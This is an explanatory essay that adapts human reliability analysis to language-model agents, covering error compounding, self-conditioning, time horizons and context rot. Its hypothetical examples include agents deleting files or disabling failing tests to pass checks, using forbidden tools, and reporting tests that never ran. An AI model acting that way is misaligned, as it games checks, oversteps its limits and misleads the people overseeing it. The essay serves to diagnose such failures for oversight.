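# Performance shaping factors for language-model agents: how working conditions cause failures, and how to tell these from failures caused by incentives

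## What performance shaping factors are, and which of them apply to a language-model agent

Human reliability analysis is an engineering discipline that estimates how often people will make errors at a defined task. It developed largely in nuclear power, where engineers could calculate how often a valve would jam and needed a comparable estimate of how often an operator would fail to open it. A performance shaping factor is a condition of the task, the surroundings or the worker that raises or lowers the chance of error, such as a badly written procedure, a sticking gauge or fatigue at the end of a night shift. Analysts use these factors to explain errors and to adjust their estimates of how often errors will occur.

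The same approach can be tried on language-model agents. An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as those for running code or searching files, and reading the results. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its prompt, tools and memory and determines when it stops. Some agent failures look like misconduct. For example, an agent may delete files it should have kept, or report that a test passed when it never ran the test. From the log alone, either failure could mean that the agent was optimizing for a score or that it had lost track of an instruction two hundred pages earlier in its input. These explanations call for different repairs, and the first is a more worrying sign of what a stronger model might do. Human reliability analysis provides terms and some calculations for analyzing the second kind of failure.

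### A nominal rate and its multipliers

An analyst starts with a nominal error rate, which is the probability of failure under ordinary conditions, and multiplies it by one number for each factor. The number is above 1 if the condition makes error more likely, below 1 if it makes error less likely, and 1 if it has no effect. *How Many Performance Shaping Factors are Necessary for Human Reliability Analysis?* (Boring, 2010) describes this calculation as common to most methods, though some weight the factors informally or rely on expert judgement.

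SPAR-H, a method widely used in the US nuclear industry, has eight factors: available time, stress and stressors, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics (including the human-machine interface), fitness for duty, and work processes. Its nominal error rate is 0.01 for diagnosis (working out what is wrong) and 0.001 for carrying out an action.

Take an operator who must diagnose a fault under high stress (multiplier 2), in a moderately complex situation (2), with a procedure that exists but is poor (5). The product of the multipliers is 20, so the estimate rises from 0.01 to 0.20. The trouble with plain multiplication is that nothing stops it at 1. Extreme stress (5), high complexity (5) and an incomplete procedure (20) give a product of 500 and a "probability" of 5. SPAR-H therefore applies a correction when three or more factors are unfavourable. With p for the nominal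 rate and M for the product of the multipliers:

corrected rate = p × M / (p × (M − 1) + 1)

In the first case this gives 0.01 × 20 / (0.01 × 19 + 1) = 0.168, and in the second 0.835.

The corrected formula multiplies the odds of failure, p / (1 − p), by M, whereas the uncorrected one multiplies the probability. Under the corrected formula, the probability of success is (1 − p) / (p × (M − 1) + 1). Dividing the corrected failure rate by this cancels the denominators and leaves M × p / (1 − p). In the example, the odds go from 0.0101 to 0.202, which is a probability of 0.168. M is therefore an odds ratio, the same quantity that a logistic regression estimates when an experiment varies several conditions at once.

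When errors are rare, multiplying the odds of failure gives almost the same result as multiplying the probability. The difference matters for agents because they may fail a hard task three times in ten under ordinary conditions. Multiplying that probability of 0.3 by 5 gives an impossible 1.5, while multiplying the odds by 5 gives a probability of 0.68. Applying the correction only from the third factor on also produces an odd result. Extreme stress and an incomplete procedure together raise the nominal error probability from 0.01 to 1.0, which means certain failure. Adding moderate complexity, a third bad condition, triggers the correction and lowers the estimate to 0.67. An adaptation of the method for agents should therefore use odds throughout.

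HEART, another method, developed in Britain in the 1980s, multiplies the nominal rate by (E − 1) × A + 1 for each condition. E is the condition's largest possible effect, and A is the analyst's judgement, between 0 and 1, of how much of that effect is present.

Boring and Blackman, in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (2007), found that SPAR-H's source documents did not clearly explain where the multipliers came from, and traced most of them to an older method, THERP (the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction). In THERP, an analyst breaks a job into steps, draws the steps as a tree of successes and failures, assigns a probability to each branch, and allows for the chance that somebody notices an error and repairs it. The standard text is Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*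 (1980), a draft that they later revised. Its data come from plant simulators, process industries, the military, field studies, experiments with artificial tasks, and expert opinion, so a multiplier of 5 is best treated as an informed guess about the size of an effect. The form of the calculation carries over to a language model, but none of the numbers do, so somebody has to measure them afresh.

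### How many factors, and whether they are independent

Analysts do not agree on how many factors a method needs. By Boring's count, methods use anywhere from one factor, when they relate success to available time alone, to about 60. A list of good practices from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has 15, though Boring thinks one of these is a general principle rather than a factor. The counts differ partly because some methods divide the factors more finely than others. SPAR-H's eight factors cover all 14 remaining items on the NRC's list, and its "ergonomics" factor combines several that the NRC lists separately.

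The more serious dispute concerns overlap. Boring discusses a proposal by the analyst Galyean to reduce the list to three factors, the individual, the organisation and the environment, on the ground that longer lists count the same effect twice. Suppose an operator is under extreme stress because there is barely enough time. SPAR-H multiplies the estimated probability of error by 10 for the shortage of time and by 5 for the stress, which raises it from 0.01 to 0.50. The shortage of time alone would have raised it to 0.10.

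Boring examined whether the factors occur together, using SPAR-H analyses of 82 incident reports from US nuclear plants, divided into 651 subtasks. For diagnosis, the rank correlation was 0.67 between available time and stress, and 0.55 between experience and work processes. For actions, it was 0.50 between time and stress, and 0.38 between time and complexity. The plants wrote the reports themselves, often with little detail on human performance, and Boring offers the figures as an example rather than a definitive account. Even so, the correlations are evidence against treating the eight factors as separate.

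But a short list can be too general to help a designer. Telling a control-room designer that the "environment" degrades performance doesn't identify anything to fix, and this is Boring's main reason for keeping the longer lists. Factors have uses besides estimating probabilities. Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, the final version of Swain and Guttmann's text, has a second stated purpose of helping readers recognise equipment, policies and written procedures that make errors more likely, so that these can be improved. A long list suits that purpose even if its items overlap. But Boring argues that dividing a probability estimate more finely doesn't make it more accurate unless the multipliers are based on data.

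Factors can fail to be independent in two ways. They may occur together, as time pressure and stress do in the plant reports, or they may act together, so that two of them do more harm in combination than their separate effects would predict. Groth (2009), in *A Data-Informed Model of Performance Shaping Factors*, calls the second case "error contexts" and proposes replacing the string of multipliers with a network of probabilities in which one factor can influence another. The question is still open, and Takao, Takeda and Kitada (2022) returned to it for SPAR-H in *Impact of Correlation between Performance Shaping Factors on Their Multipliers*. The NRC's newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, models the failure of an action using cognitive failure modes as well as factors. The NRC has paid for a review by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) of the technical basis for how the method converts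 factors into probabilities.

The first problem is much easier to deal with in agents. Researchers can't vary available time and stress independently in a real reactor crew's emergencies, but they can test an agent on every combination of short or long task and clean or cluttered input. The second problem remains, since two conditions may have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, but the same experiment measures that difference.

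### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

An error rate doesn't distinguish between kinds of error. To do that, safety engineers usually turn to the British psychologist James Reason, who in *Human Error* (1990) sorted unsafe acts by what the person intended. In a slip, the plan is right but the person carries out an action wrongly, such as pressing the neighbouring button. In a lapse, the person forgets a step. In a mistake, the person does what they planned, but the plan was wrong. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, usually by someone who means no harm and wants to save time or get the job done. Reason separated sabotage from ordinary violations because a saboteur intends the damage as well as the breach.

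Suppose a user asks an agent to free some disk space but keep last week's logs, and the agent deletes the logs. The agent's command history would contain the same delete command in each of four cases. The agent may have made a slip, getting one character of a folder's path wrong. It may have had a lapse, because the instruction about the logs was so far back in its input that it no longer affected what the model did. It may have made a mistake, inferring from a misleading folder name that the logs were temporary files. Or it may have committed a violation, deleting the logs despite an instruction in plain view because that was the quickest way to pass an automatic check on free space.

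Reason's scheme depends on intention, and we can at least ask a person what they intended. An agent often writes out reasoning before it acts, which is some evidence of intention, but that reasoning may not match what produced the action. A distinction based on behaviour is therefore useful.

A *condition-driven failure* is explained by the working conditions, and its direction does not depend on what the agent stands to gain. In a *payoff-tracking failure*, whether the agent fails, or in which direction, depends on a reward, a score or a goal that the agent pursues against the intent of its principal, the person or organisation it works for. The payoff can be as small as a pass mark on a test. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes logs from a folder with a misleading name, and the deletion also helps it pass a check on free space. If the folder name caused the deletion, the agent should keep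 deleting logs at about the same rate when the check is removed, and stop when the folder is renamed. If the agent deleted the logs to pass the check, it should stop when the check is removed, but not when the folder is renamed.

Reason's types do not divide neatly into condition-driven and incentive-driven failures. Slips and lapses will mostly be condition-driven, but mistakes are harder to classify. An agent that misreads an ambiguous instruction has made a mistake, but if it repeatedly picks whichever reading scores higher, its errors follow the reward even though no single step breaks a rule. Conditions can also contribute to violations. For example, an agent whose permitted tool is broken might finish the job with a forbidden one. This violation would probably never occur if the tool worked, and it would not occur without the goal of finishing the job. An investigator who insists on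 a single cause will get this case wrong, because the broken tool made a violation more likely while the goal led the agent to choose the forbidden tool.

Human reliability analysis includes motives in its lists of performance shaping factors, so those lists don't separate working conditions from incentives. Swain and Guttmann list "Rewards, Recognition, and Benefits" as a characteristic of the work situation, alongside working hours and the supply of tools. Groth includes morale, motivation and attitude among the personal factors, with compliance as one of the subheadings. This makes sense for estimating how often operators leave a valve shut, since resentment and tiredness may each lead them to do so. It is less useful for finding out whether an agent has picked up a bad goal, which requires treating payoffs as a separate variable from working conditions.

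### Which factors carry over to agents

Four of the human factors have a fairly direct counterpart. Three more have a partial one, and one has none that is clear.

| Human factor | Counterpart for an agent | How good the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Task length: the number of steps that must all go right | Good, though a short task can also be intricate |
| Workload (SPAR-H: stress and stressors) | Context load: how much text the model must take in, and how much of it is irrelevant | Good for load; no claim about felt stress |
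| Procedures | Instructions: the prompt, the task description, standing rules | Close |
| Instruments (SPAR-H: ergonomics) | Tools: what they return, how they report errors, whether their descriptions are true | Close |
| Available time | Limits on steps, on computing time or on the length of output | Partial; it matters only where the harness sets a limit |
| Experience and training | The model's training | Partial; usually fixed while the agent works |
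| Work processes | The harness: memory, checks, handovers between agents | Partial |
| Fitness for duty, fatigue | None clear | See below |

Some of the older factors fit agents well. Swain and Guttmann treat "information load" as part of complexity, include a task's demands on long- and short-term memory, and list the display of nonessential information as a control-room fault. Groth has a factor for "passive information load". A model with forty irrelevant files in its context window, the text it can read at once, is in a similar position to an operator facing a wall of lamps when only two matter.

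Factors in the table can also overlap. A long task usually produces a lot of text, so task length and context load will rise together in ordinary use, much as time pressure and stress did in the plant reports. When an agent fails at step 150, the cause may be the number of steps or the amount of old tool output in its context. Separating the two requires a test that varies one and holds the other constant.

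When an agent gets worse late in a long run, the decline belongs under context load, not fatigue. Human fatigue builds up in the body and lasts until the person rests, but an engineer can start a fresh session that carries over nothing from the old one except the essential facts copied into it. Fitness for duty covers illness, drugs and lack of sleep. The nearest equivalent for an agent would be a faulty installation of the model, which is better treated as a software defect.

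### Where the analogy breaks

The largest difference favours the study of agents. Human reliability analysis has always been short of data, because serious accidents are rare and no crew can live through the same one twice without remembering it. Groth gives the limits of the data as a reason for valuing her method above the particular models she built with it. With an agent, an engineer can restore the starting state and run the same task 400 times. If it fails in 40 of those runs, the failure rate is 10 per cent with a margin of about 3 points either way. The engineer can then rewrite one sentence of the instructions and run it 400 times more. This is how one obtains a nominal rate and an odds ratio by measurement, where a human reliability analyst would often have to ask an expert. (Cheap reruns have their own limit: 400 runs of one task give no guide to the next task.)

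The other difference puts agents at a disadvantage. Plants guard against error by having a second person check the first, which works to the extent that the two fail for different reasons. Swain and Guttmann distinguish five levels of dependence between one task and the next, from zero to complete. In THERP's equations, if a step's own failure probability is p, a failure on the previous step raises it to (1 + 19p) / 20 under low dependence, (1 + 6p) / 7 under moderate, (1 + p) / 2 under high, and 1 under complete dependence. Suppose an operator and a checker each fail once in a hundred times. If they are independent, an error gets past both once in 10,000 times. Under high dependence it does so about once in 200, and under complete dependence the checker adds nothing.

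Two copies of one model have the same training and the same blind spots. If a misleading folder name fooled the first copy, it will quite likely fool the second, so a developer who has one copy review another's work should start from the high end of that scale until tests show otherwise. Shared faults also make incidents harder to interpret. When ten human operators in ten plants make the same wrong move, an investigator suspects a common instruction or incentive. Ten copies of a model may make the same wrong move only because they are the same model, so their agreement is weak evidence of a shared motive.

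## Task length: how small errors add up over many steps

A long task gives an agent more chances to fail than a short one. If a task has t steps that must all go right, and the agent gets each step right with probability p, it completes the task without an error with probability p^t, which shrinks as t grows. Researchers call this *error compounding*. An agent that gets 99 steps in 100 right will finish a 10-step task 90 per cent of the time, a 100-step task 37 per cent of the time, and a 500-step task less than 1 per cent of the time.

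To find how long a task the agent can finish at a chosen success rate s, set p^t equal to s and take logarithms of both sides:

horizon = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a 50 per cent success rate and p = 0.99, this is −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
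| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When errors are rare, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that tests made of short questions understate progress. Raising accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent looks like a small gain on such a test, but it makes the horizon ten times longer.

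The formula also affects how one should measure every other working condition. Suppose cluttered input triples the odds of an error at each step, from a starting accuracy of 0.99. Success on a 10-step task falls from 90 to 74 per cent, and success on a 100-step task falls from 37 to 5 per cent. The odds ratio for failing the whole task is 3.3 at 10 steps and about 11 at 100 steps, although the clutter has the same effect on each step. An odds ratio measured at one task length therefore doesn't apply to another unless it is first converted to a rate per step.

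All of this assumes that the chance of an error is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and that the agent never repairs an error.

### The error rate can rise during a task

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption of a constant error rate with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the experimenters supplied a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. They counted a turn as correct if the model had correctly updated its own previous total, so an early error did not make every later turn count as wrong.

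The study tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the share of runs still free of errors dropped below half within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn, that drop would take 69 turns. For it to happen by turn 15, a constant accuracy would have to be about 95.5 per cent, which doesn't fit a near-perfect first step. The accuracy of individual turns fell as the runs went on.

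There were two plausible reasons for the fall. The growing length of the conversation might have degraded the model's performance regardless of its content, which is a separate condition called context load. Or the model might have been imitating its own mistakes. A language model learns largely by predicting how a text continues, and a text with many wrong sums is likely to continue with another one. Sinha and colleagues call a model's tendency to err more after its own errors *self-conditioning*.

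In an ordinary run, the conversation gets longer as the model's errors accumulate, so the experimenters separated the two causes by replacing the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen proportion of errors. They then measured accuracy at turn 100. This is a counterfactual edit, a rerun of the same situation with one element changed. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, and the length of the conversation must account for that loss. When the experimenters put more errors into a history of the same length, accuracy fell further, which length cannot explain.

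In larger models, task length alone no longer hurt performance, but the models' own earlier errors still did. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but they did worse as the share of errors in the history rose.

Reasoning models, which are trained through reinforcement learning to write out their working before they answer, did much better. In this mode, the Qwen3 models had about the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons and don't choose between them. The training may reward getting the task right over continuing the text plausibly, or the model may treat each turn afresh because the software removes the working from earlier turns. The models' written working did not refer back to their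 earlier answers.

A change to the harness also helped models without reasoning. In a test on Gemma3-12B, a sliding window kept only the most recent turns in the model's input, and the smaller the window, the longer the model lasted. But in this task the running total contains everything the next step needs. An agent that had to remember an instruction from the first turn would lose it once that turn left the window. Asking models to recheck their previous totals worked less well. It helped the Gemma3 models in early turns, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner, and they then collapsed faster. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

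The experiment isolates a cause cleanly, but it uses mental arithmetic, and the result for reasoning models comes from one model family, so it is unclear how far the findings carry over to agents. To examine more realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20 per cent of failures on GAIA (research questions), 48 per cent on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world) and 33 per cent on WebShop (online shopping). These figures are much weaker evidence than the edited histories, because a label on a transcript can't establish whether an agent that repeats a bad search is copying its own mistake or just facing the same obstacle with the same abilities.

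Reasoning also let models do much longer tasks within a single turn. Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and measured the longest list each could sum correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. The large models without written reasoning managed no more than six words. GPT-5, a reasoning model from 2025, managed 2,176, which corresponds to one error in about 9,750 steps under the compounding formula. Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, or one error in about 1,900 steps.

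### Recovery, and the steps that defeat it

The assumption that errors are final is too pessimistic for much of what agents do. An agent that writes a faulty line of code may see the program crash and correct the line. If it repairs a fraction r of its errors before they do damage, only a fraction 1 − r count. With an accuracy of 0.99 per step and nine errors in ten repaired, the effective error rate is 0.001, and the 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to 693. Noticing more mistakes can therefore help as much as a tenfold reduction in the error rate per step.

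Some ways of protecting an agent from its own earlier errors make recovery harder. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, studied this with two puzzles, and gave the models the winning strategy so that they only had to carry it out. The puzzles were the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, and Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of n coloured pieces change places along a row by sliding and jumping, in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In the strictest set-up, called atomic decomposition, a fresh copy of the model handled each move and saw only the current position. Because the copies never saw earlier errors, they couldn't imitate them. They also couldn't notice them, so a single wrong position ruined the rest of the game.

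Whether this mattered depended on how the errors were spread across moves. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini got no move wrong more than 8 per cent of the time. In Checkers Jumping, it made almost no errors on most moves but failed more than half the time on a few once the puzzle size, n, reached 12. These hard moves tended to involve long rows of identical pieces, and o4-mini typically left one out when writing the new position. Different models struggled with largely different moves, so the difficulty depended partly on the model.

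If wrong attempts at a move all agree with one another, majority voting helps only when each attempt is more likely to be right than wrong. With three independent attempts and an error rate of 8 per cent, the majority is wrong about 2 per cent of the time. With an error rate of 60 per cent, the majority is wrong 65 per cent of the time, and adding more votes makes this more likely. An average error rate can hide moves that fail this often. A 195-move puzzle has no chance of success if one move always fails, even if the average accuracy is 99.5 per cent.

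Pushkin and Abbé's remedy, LEAD, gives the model a little context back. Several copies first propose the next move. If they all agree, the system accepts it. If they disagree, the system asks the model to play out eight moves at a time, starting both from the current position and from the one before it, and keeps only the continuations that match the moves already made. It then takes a vote among them on the disputed move. A model that fails on a move when it comes first may get it right when it arrives there from an earlier position. The success rates for o4-mini, each from 50 runs, were:

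| Method | n = 11 (143 moves) | n = 12 (168 moves) | n = 13 (195 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each move in isolation | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Isolation with voting | 76% | 16% | 0% |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% | 76% |

The gain requires many more tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). At n = 13, LEAD used about 7 million per solution, compared with about 460,000 for isolated moves. A unanimous wrong answer is still accepted, so on the longest puzzles Pushkin and Abbé had to collect 70 proposals per move to make false agreement less likely.

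The experiment also found that self-conditioning can help. When GPT-5.2 got the first move of a sequence right, it tended to stay accurate for the rest of the sequence. Deleting all of a model's history therefore removes the helpful effects along with the harmful ones. Pushkin and Abbé found that GPT-5.2 did better on the larger puzzles when it could play several moves before a restart than when it could play only one.

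### Measuring length in human working time

Counting steps works for puzzles, but steps in real work vary too much in size, from opening a file to redesigning a database. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on mostly software-related tasks and had models attempt the same ones. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model made around eight attempts per task, and METR then fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve of success against the logarithm of the human time. A model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which that curve gives a 50% success rate, regardless of how long the model itself takes.

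Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for these curves: the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, which survival analysts call a constant hazard. Success then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent that succeeds half the time on a one-hour task succeeds a quarter of the time on a two-hour task. This is the compounding formula with minutes in place of steps, so it predicts the ratio between any two horizons. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord thought that was close enough, given the noise in the data.

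Later models fit a constant hazard less well. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. With a constant hazard and the same 50% horizon, its 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes, and it would have failed on 6% of 27-minute tasks rather than the 20% given by the fitted curve.

### What the gap between the horizons shows

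A natural interpretation is that the agent's risk of failure declines as it works. It often goes wrong early, perhaps because it misunderstands the task, but it usually finishes if it starts well. Ord adopted this view in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), dropping the assumption of a constant hazard. He relied on a reanalysis that fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. This curve has an extra parameter, which is 1 if the hazard is constant, below 1 if it falls, and above 1 if it rises. The estimates were about 0.6 for most models and 0.37 for people. A lower estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 would have explained its unusual gap, but its estimate was much like those of other models, and Ord wrote that he was "pretty puzzled".

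But the same gap can appear even if no agent gets steadier during a task. Suppose the hazard is constant within every task, but the agent's half-life is 30 minutes on half the tasks and 10 hours on the other half. Averaged over the whole set, success reaches 80 per cent at about 20 minutes and 50 per cent at about 97 minutes, a ratio of 0.21. The hazard seems to fall because the agent tends to fail early on the hard tasks, so the longer successes come mostly from the easy ones. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

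METR's data contain strong signs of such differences. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian found that every attempt ended the same way for 83 per cent of model-task pairs. If the attempts had been independent, this would have happened for about 60 per cent of pairs. An agent with a 50 per cent success rate on tasks of a given length may therefore solve half of them nearly every time and the other half almost never.

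Zhao also shows mathematically that you can't tell from a curve like METR's whether the hazard within each task falls, stays constant or rises. If the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for Claude Opus 4.5, all three could produce the same curve, given suitable differences between tasks.

Repeated attempts at a task give more evidence about whether the hazard changes during it. If the hazard is constant, completing a 30-minute task twice is as hard as completing a 60-minute task of the same kind once. If the hazard rises during a task, the single long task is harder than the two short ones. Zhao compared pairs of attempts in METR's data and found that, for the median frontier model in the original release, succeeding twice was about as hard as succeeding once on a task only 1.3 times as long. This suggests a rising hazard, the opposite of Ord's later view. Neither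 of METR's two data releases contains clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model.

The result depends on assumptions that can't be tested with METR's data, chiefly that a longer task behaves like a shorter one continued and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. It also depends on which tasks are included. In the newer release, nine of ten frontier models showed the pattern clearly, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks whose human completion times METR had measured rather than estimated. An apparent rise may also only mean that difficulty for the agent grows faster than human time does. To settle the question, researchers would need to test agents repeatedly on the same task at several lengths, which is close to what Sinha and colleagues did with their running total.

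Time horizons are a poor guide to how often an agent fails on small, easy steps, which make up most of its work and which it nearly always gets right. Ord notes that the Weibull curve and METR's own curve fit the data about equally well, yet the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long. An analyst who wants a nominal error rate for easy steps therefore needs to measure it separately, by rerunning easy tasks many times.

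### How far to trust the newest horizons

Models' time horizons are now so long that METR's tasks can barely measure them. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so the results did little to establish an upper limit. In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a second-hand account of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models remained weaker on work that calls for judgement. They designed evaluations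 for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

The same proportional increase in human time doesn't always add the same difficulty for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI models hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and climbs steadily outside that range. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes therefore adds much less difficulty than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

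Other critics doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the human times came from a small, unrepresentative group of people and that the tasks can be scored automatically. He also cites METR's own admission that few of its tasks penalize a single mistake. An agent that can recover from its errors in a test may have a much shorter horizon where one wrong command can't be undone. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that horizons on real research work are far shorter than the benchmark implies, and that the gap is widening. These criticisms don't undermine the finding that success falls as tasks get longer, but they are a reason not to use a published horizon as an error rate for some other job.

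### Why length says little about motive

Suppose an agent has a one in a thousand chance of deleting the wrong file at each step. It will do so in about 1 per cent of its 10-step tasks and 9.5 per cent of its 100-step tasks. Task length alone explains the difference, and an agent with no incentive to delete the files would produce the same figures, though someone comparing them might suspect that the agent behaves worse when it has more freedom.

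Deliberate misconduct follows the same arithmetic. Suppose an agent disables a failing test whenever it gets the chance, which is once in a thousand steps on average. It will do so in 1 per cent of 10-step tasks and 39 per cent of 500-step tasks. Longer runs give agents more chances both to act on a bad goal and to make careless mistakes. Developers therefore have good reason to watch long runs more closely, but they can't tell from the rise in incidents whether an agent is careless or has a bad goal.

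Counting failures per step, or per opportunity, removes the part of the increase that comes from length alone. If the rate per step still climbs late in a run, the cause could be self-conditioning, or the agent could have discovered by then that the honest method won't work and a shortcut will.

The direction of the errors is more informative. Suppose an agent adds up expenses and has to stay within a budget. If it is only losing accuracy over a long list, some of its wrong totals should be too high and others too low. If they are too low mainly when the true total is over budget, the errors follow the incentive to stay within budget, which the length of the list doesn't explain.

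Self-conditioning can also make an accidental lapse look like a deliberate choice. An agent that skips a safety check at step 40 may skip the checks at steps 60, 80 and 100 because it is continuing the pattern. To test this, an investigator can go back to step 60, change the record to show that the check at step 40 was completed, and let the agent carry on. If it now performs the later checks, its own history probably caused the omissions. If it still skips them, the investigator has to look for another cause, such as a reward for finishing quickly.

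## Context load and distractors: too much text, and text that misleads

The text that builds up in an agent's context can cause failures regardless of the number of steps. Engineers call the resulting decline in performance "context rot", a name that covers several effects. Extra text may degrade the model's work even if it is blank. The item the agent needs may sit where the model uses it poorly. Or the surrounding text may resemble that item so closely that the agent picks the wrong one. An experimenter has to hold the other effects constant to isolate one of them.

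| Effect | What the experimenter varies | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | The length of blank or meaningless filler | The needed text, and its distance from the question |
| Position | Where the needed text stands | The total length and the wording |
| Resemblance | Whether the filler looks relevant | The total length, and the position of the needed text |

### Blank filler

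Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, took short problems that models usually solve and inserted filler between the facts of each problem and the question that followed. They separately tested whether the model could recite the facts and the question exactly. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, the small model Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, as well as it did without filler. But its accuracy in solving them fell by 24 per cent, so it could find the facts and still fail to use them.

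Essays used as filler might distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with spaces, and accuracy still fell. The spaces also separated the evidence from the question. When the researchers moved all the spaces before the evidence and the question, the losses at 30,000 tokens still reached 20 per cent for Llama and 17 per cent for Mistral-7B, another small model. They also tested a version with the filler back between the evidence and the question, but blocked the model from attending to it, and Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list dropped from 97 to 47 per cent.

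Du and colleagues conclude that length alone does harm. The test with blocked filler shows only that distance between the evidence and the question does harm, because the model can't read the filler. The test with the evidence beside the question removes that distance but leaves spaces the model can read, and no single test removes both the distance and the readable filler.

Larger models lost much less accuracy. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still added the numbers perfectly. On school maths problems, GPT-4o lost 7 points and Gemini gained 6.

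Newer models can handle far more text. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents programming and research tasks that take hours, and varied how much text could build up before the harness replaced it with a summary. Scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed between limits of 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. A higher limit means more text in context but fewer summaries, so the two effects may cancel out. Frequent summaries did more harm than extra text to GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context window. It scored 0.38 on reproducing research papers at the lowest limit and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above.

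Agents still have trouble with long web searches. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) studies four flagship models on three benchmarks and describes their typical failure as an inconclusive search. Managing the context made the models explore further. Someone who saw only the final answer might have blamed the failure on laziness.

### Where the needed text stands

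In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that models used a fact in the middle of a long input less well than one near either end, an effect they called "lost in the middle". Du and colleagues put their evidence in the two favourable positions and still saw performance decline, so position can't account for all of context rot.

The position of a standing instruction also affects whether it survives when a model summarises its own history. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, inserted a user's rule into 100,000-token histories of agent work and had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b summarise them. The summaries kept the rule 36 per cent of the time when it was at the beginning, 57 per cent in the middle and 80 per cent at the end. Halving the length of the history raised retention to 59 per cent for rules at the beginning, but barely changed it for rules at the end,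 at 81 per cent. Retention seems to depend on how far the rule is from the request to summarise, which puts rules at a disadvantage because people usually state them at the beginning.

### Text that looks relevant

Work from 2023 also found that adding an irrelevant sentence to a school maths problem could make a model get it wrong. Letting a reasoning model think for longer doesn't always help. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that longer reasoning didn't reduce models' accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks, but did reduce it on other tasks built for the study.

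*Lost in the Noise* (2026) tested this with distractors that resemble the needed text. The experimenters generated five answers to each question, sorted them by length and compared the accuracy of the short and long ones. Without distractors, longer reasoning went with higher accuracy on two of the benchmarks, including TauBench-Retail, in which an agent handles customer requests. With distractors, longer reasoning went with lower accuracy for every model on every benchmark. Because the experimenters compared answers to the same question, the drop can't be explained by harder questions getting longer answers. But the extra reasoning may not have caused the errors, since a model that is already confused may write more.

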